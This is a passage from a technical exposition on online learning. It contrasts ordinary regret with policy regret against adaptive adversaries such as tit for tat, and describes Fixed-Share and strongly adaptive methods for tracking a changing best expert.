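Defecting gains at least 0.2 more than cooperating in each round, whatever the opponent does. A learner with low regret must therefore defect in almost every round, and it gains about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, whereas always cooperating would have gained 6,000. Yet always cooperating has regret 4,000, because regret compares it with always defecting against an opponent who keeps cooperating.

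Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different score. Let $f_t(i_1,\dots,i_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ of a learner who has followed the experts $i_1,\dots,i_t$. Ordinary regret compares the learner with $\sum_tf_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},i)$, which changes only the current choice. *Policy regret* compares it with

$$\min_i\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(i,i,\dots,i),$$

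the loss of someone who followed expert $i$ from the start and received the adversary's answers to that. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation has policy regret 0 and constant defection about 4,000. An algorithm that lowers its ordinary regret by provoking losses for everyone is, in their words, "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that, against some adversaries, every learner with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret, and vice versa.

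No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary. With two experts, the learner follows one of them, say A, in round 1 with probability at least 1/2. The adversary sets both losses to 0 in that round. From then on, both experts lose 1 in every round if the learner began with A, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is at least $(T-1)/2$ whatever it does after round 1, whereas always following B would have given a loss of 0. The learner's ordinary regret is 0, because the two experts always have equal losses.

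The learner can do better if the adversary remembers only the learner's last $m$ choices. The learner then follows one expert for a whole block of rounds and updates its weights only between blocks. After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the losses are the same as if it had always followed that expert. Longer blocks reduce the number of these initial rounds but leave fewer updates, and the best length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, even if the learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed. Tit for tat depends only on the learner's last move, so such a learner would discover that cooperation leads to lower losses. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes bounded memory, but in a more general kind of game.

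Ordinary regret is still a sound measure when outcomes do not depend on the learner, because $f_t$ then depends only on the current choice, and ordinary regret and policy regret are equal. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues give weather prediction as an example. They also find that the two measures do not conflict in some games where the opponent reacts. If both players use low-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves barely changes the algorithm's probabilities, both also have low policy regret. Exponential weights is stable, but tit for tat is not.

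### A changing best expert

A single fixed expert can be a weak benchmark even when the outcomes don't depend on the learner's predictions. Suppose expert A is right in the first 5,000 rounds and wrong in the next 5,000, and expert B is the reverse. By the middle of the game, exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 puts almost all its weight on A. B's weight takes about 5,000 more rounds to catch up, so the learner loses nearly 5,000. Its regret is still about zero because each expert also loses 5,000, although switching from A to B at the midpoint would have avoided all loss.

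Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compete with the best way of dividing the game into stretches and assigning an expert to each. One could make every sequence of experts with at most $s$ switches into an expert of its own, but for 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and $s=5$ this gives about $10^{36}$ of them. The Fixed-Share algorithm gets nearly the same guarantee with one weight per expert. After each ordinary update it takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the $N$ experts:

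$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,w_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}\qquad\text{(with weights that add up to 1)}.$$

No expert's share can now fall below $\alpha/N$. In the example with A and B, setting $\alpha=1/10{,}000$ lets B overtake A in fewer than 100 rounds.

The rule is equivalent to running exponential weights over all sequences of experts, if the starting weight of a sequence is the probability that a random process produces it. The process starts with a random expert and, before each later round, draws a new one with probability $\alpha$. A sequence with $s$ switches has a starting weight of at least

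$$\frac1N\left(\frac\alpha N\right)^{s}(1-\alpha)^{T-1-s}.$$

Under log loss, the learner's extra loss over that sequence is at most minus the logarithm of this weight. For $\alpha=s/(T-1)$ this bound is of order $s\log N+s\log(T/s)$, the same form as Herbster and Warmuth's. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 rounds and five switches, it is 84, compared with 6.9 for a single fixed expert. When the loss is the number of mistakes, the corresponding regret bounds are about 650 and 186. Tracking therefore has the better guarantee only if switching reduces the benchmark's mistakes by more than about 460. Beyond roughly 450 switches in 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is no better than that of always predicting 1/2.

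Fixed-Share needs a good guess of $s$ to set $\alpha$. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) removes this requirement with a learner whose regret is low on every interval of rounds, not only over the whole game. Its regret on an interval of length $\tau$ is of order $(\sqrt{\ln N}+\log T)\sqrt\tau$. Summing this bound over the stretches between switches gives a tracking bound that holds for every number of switches at once and is larger than the Fixed-Share bound by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log T}$.
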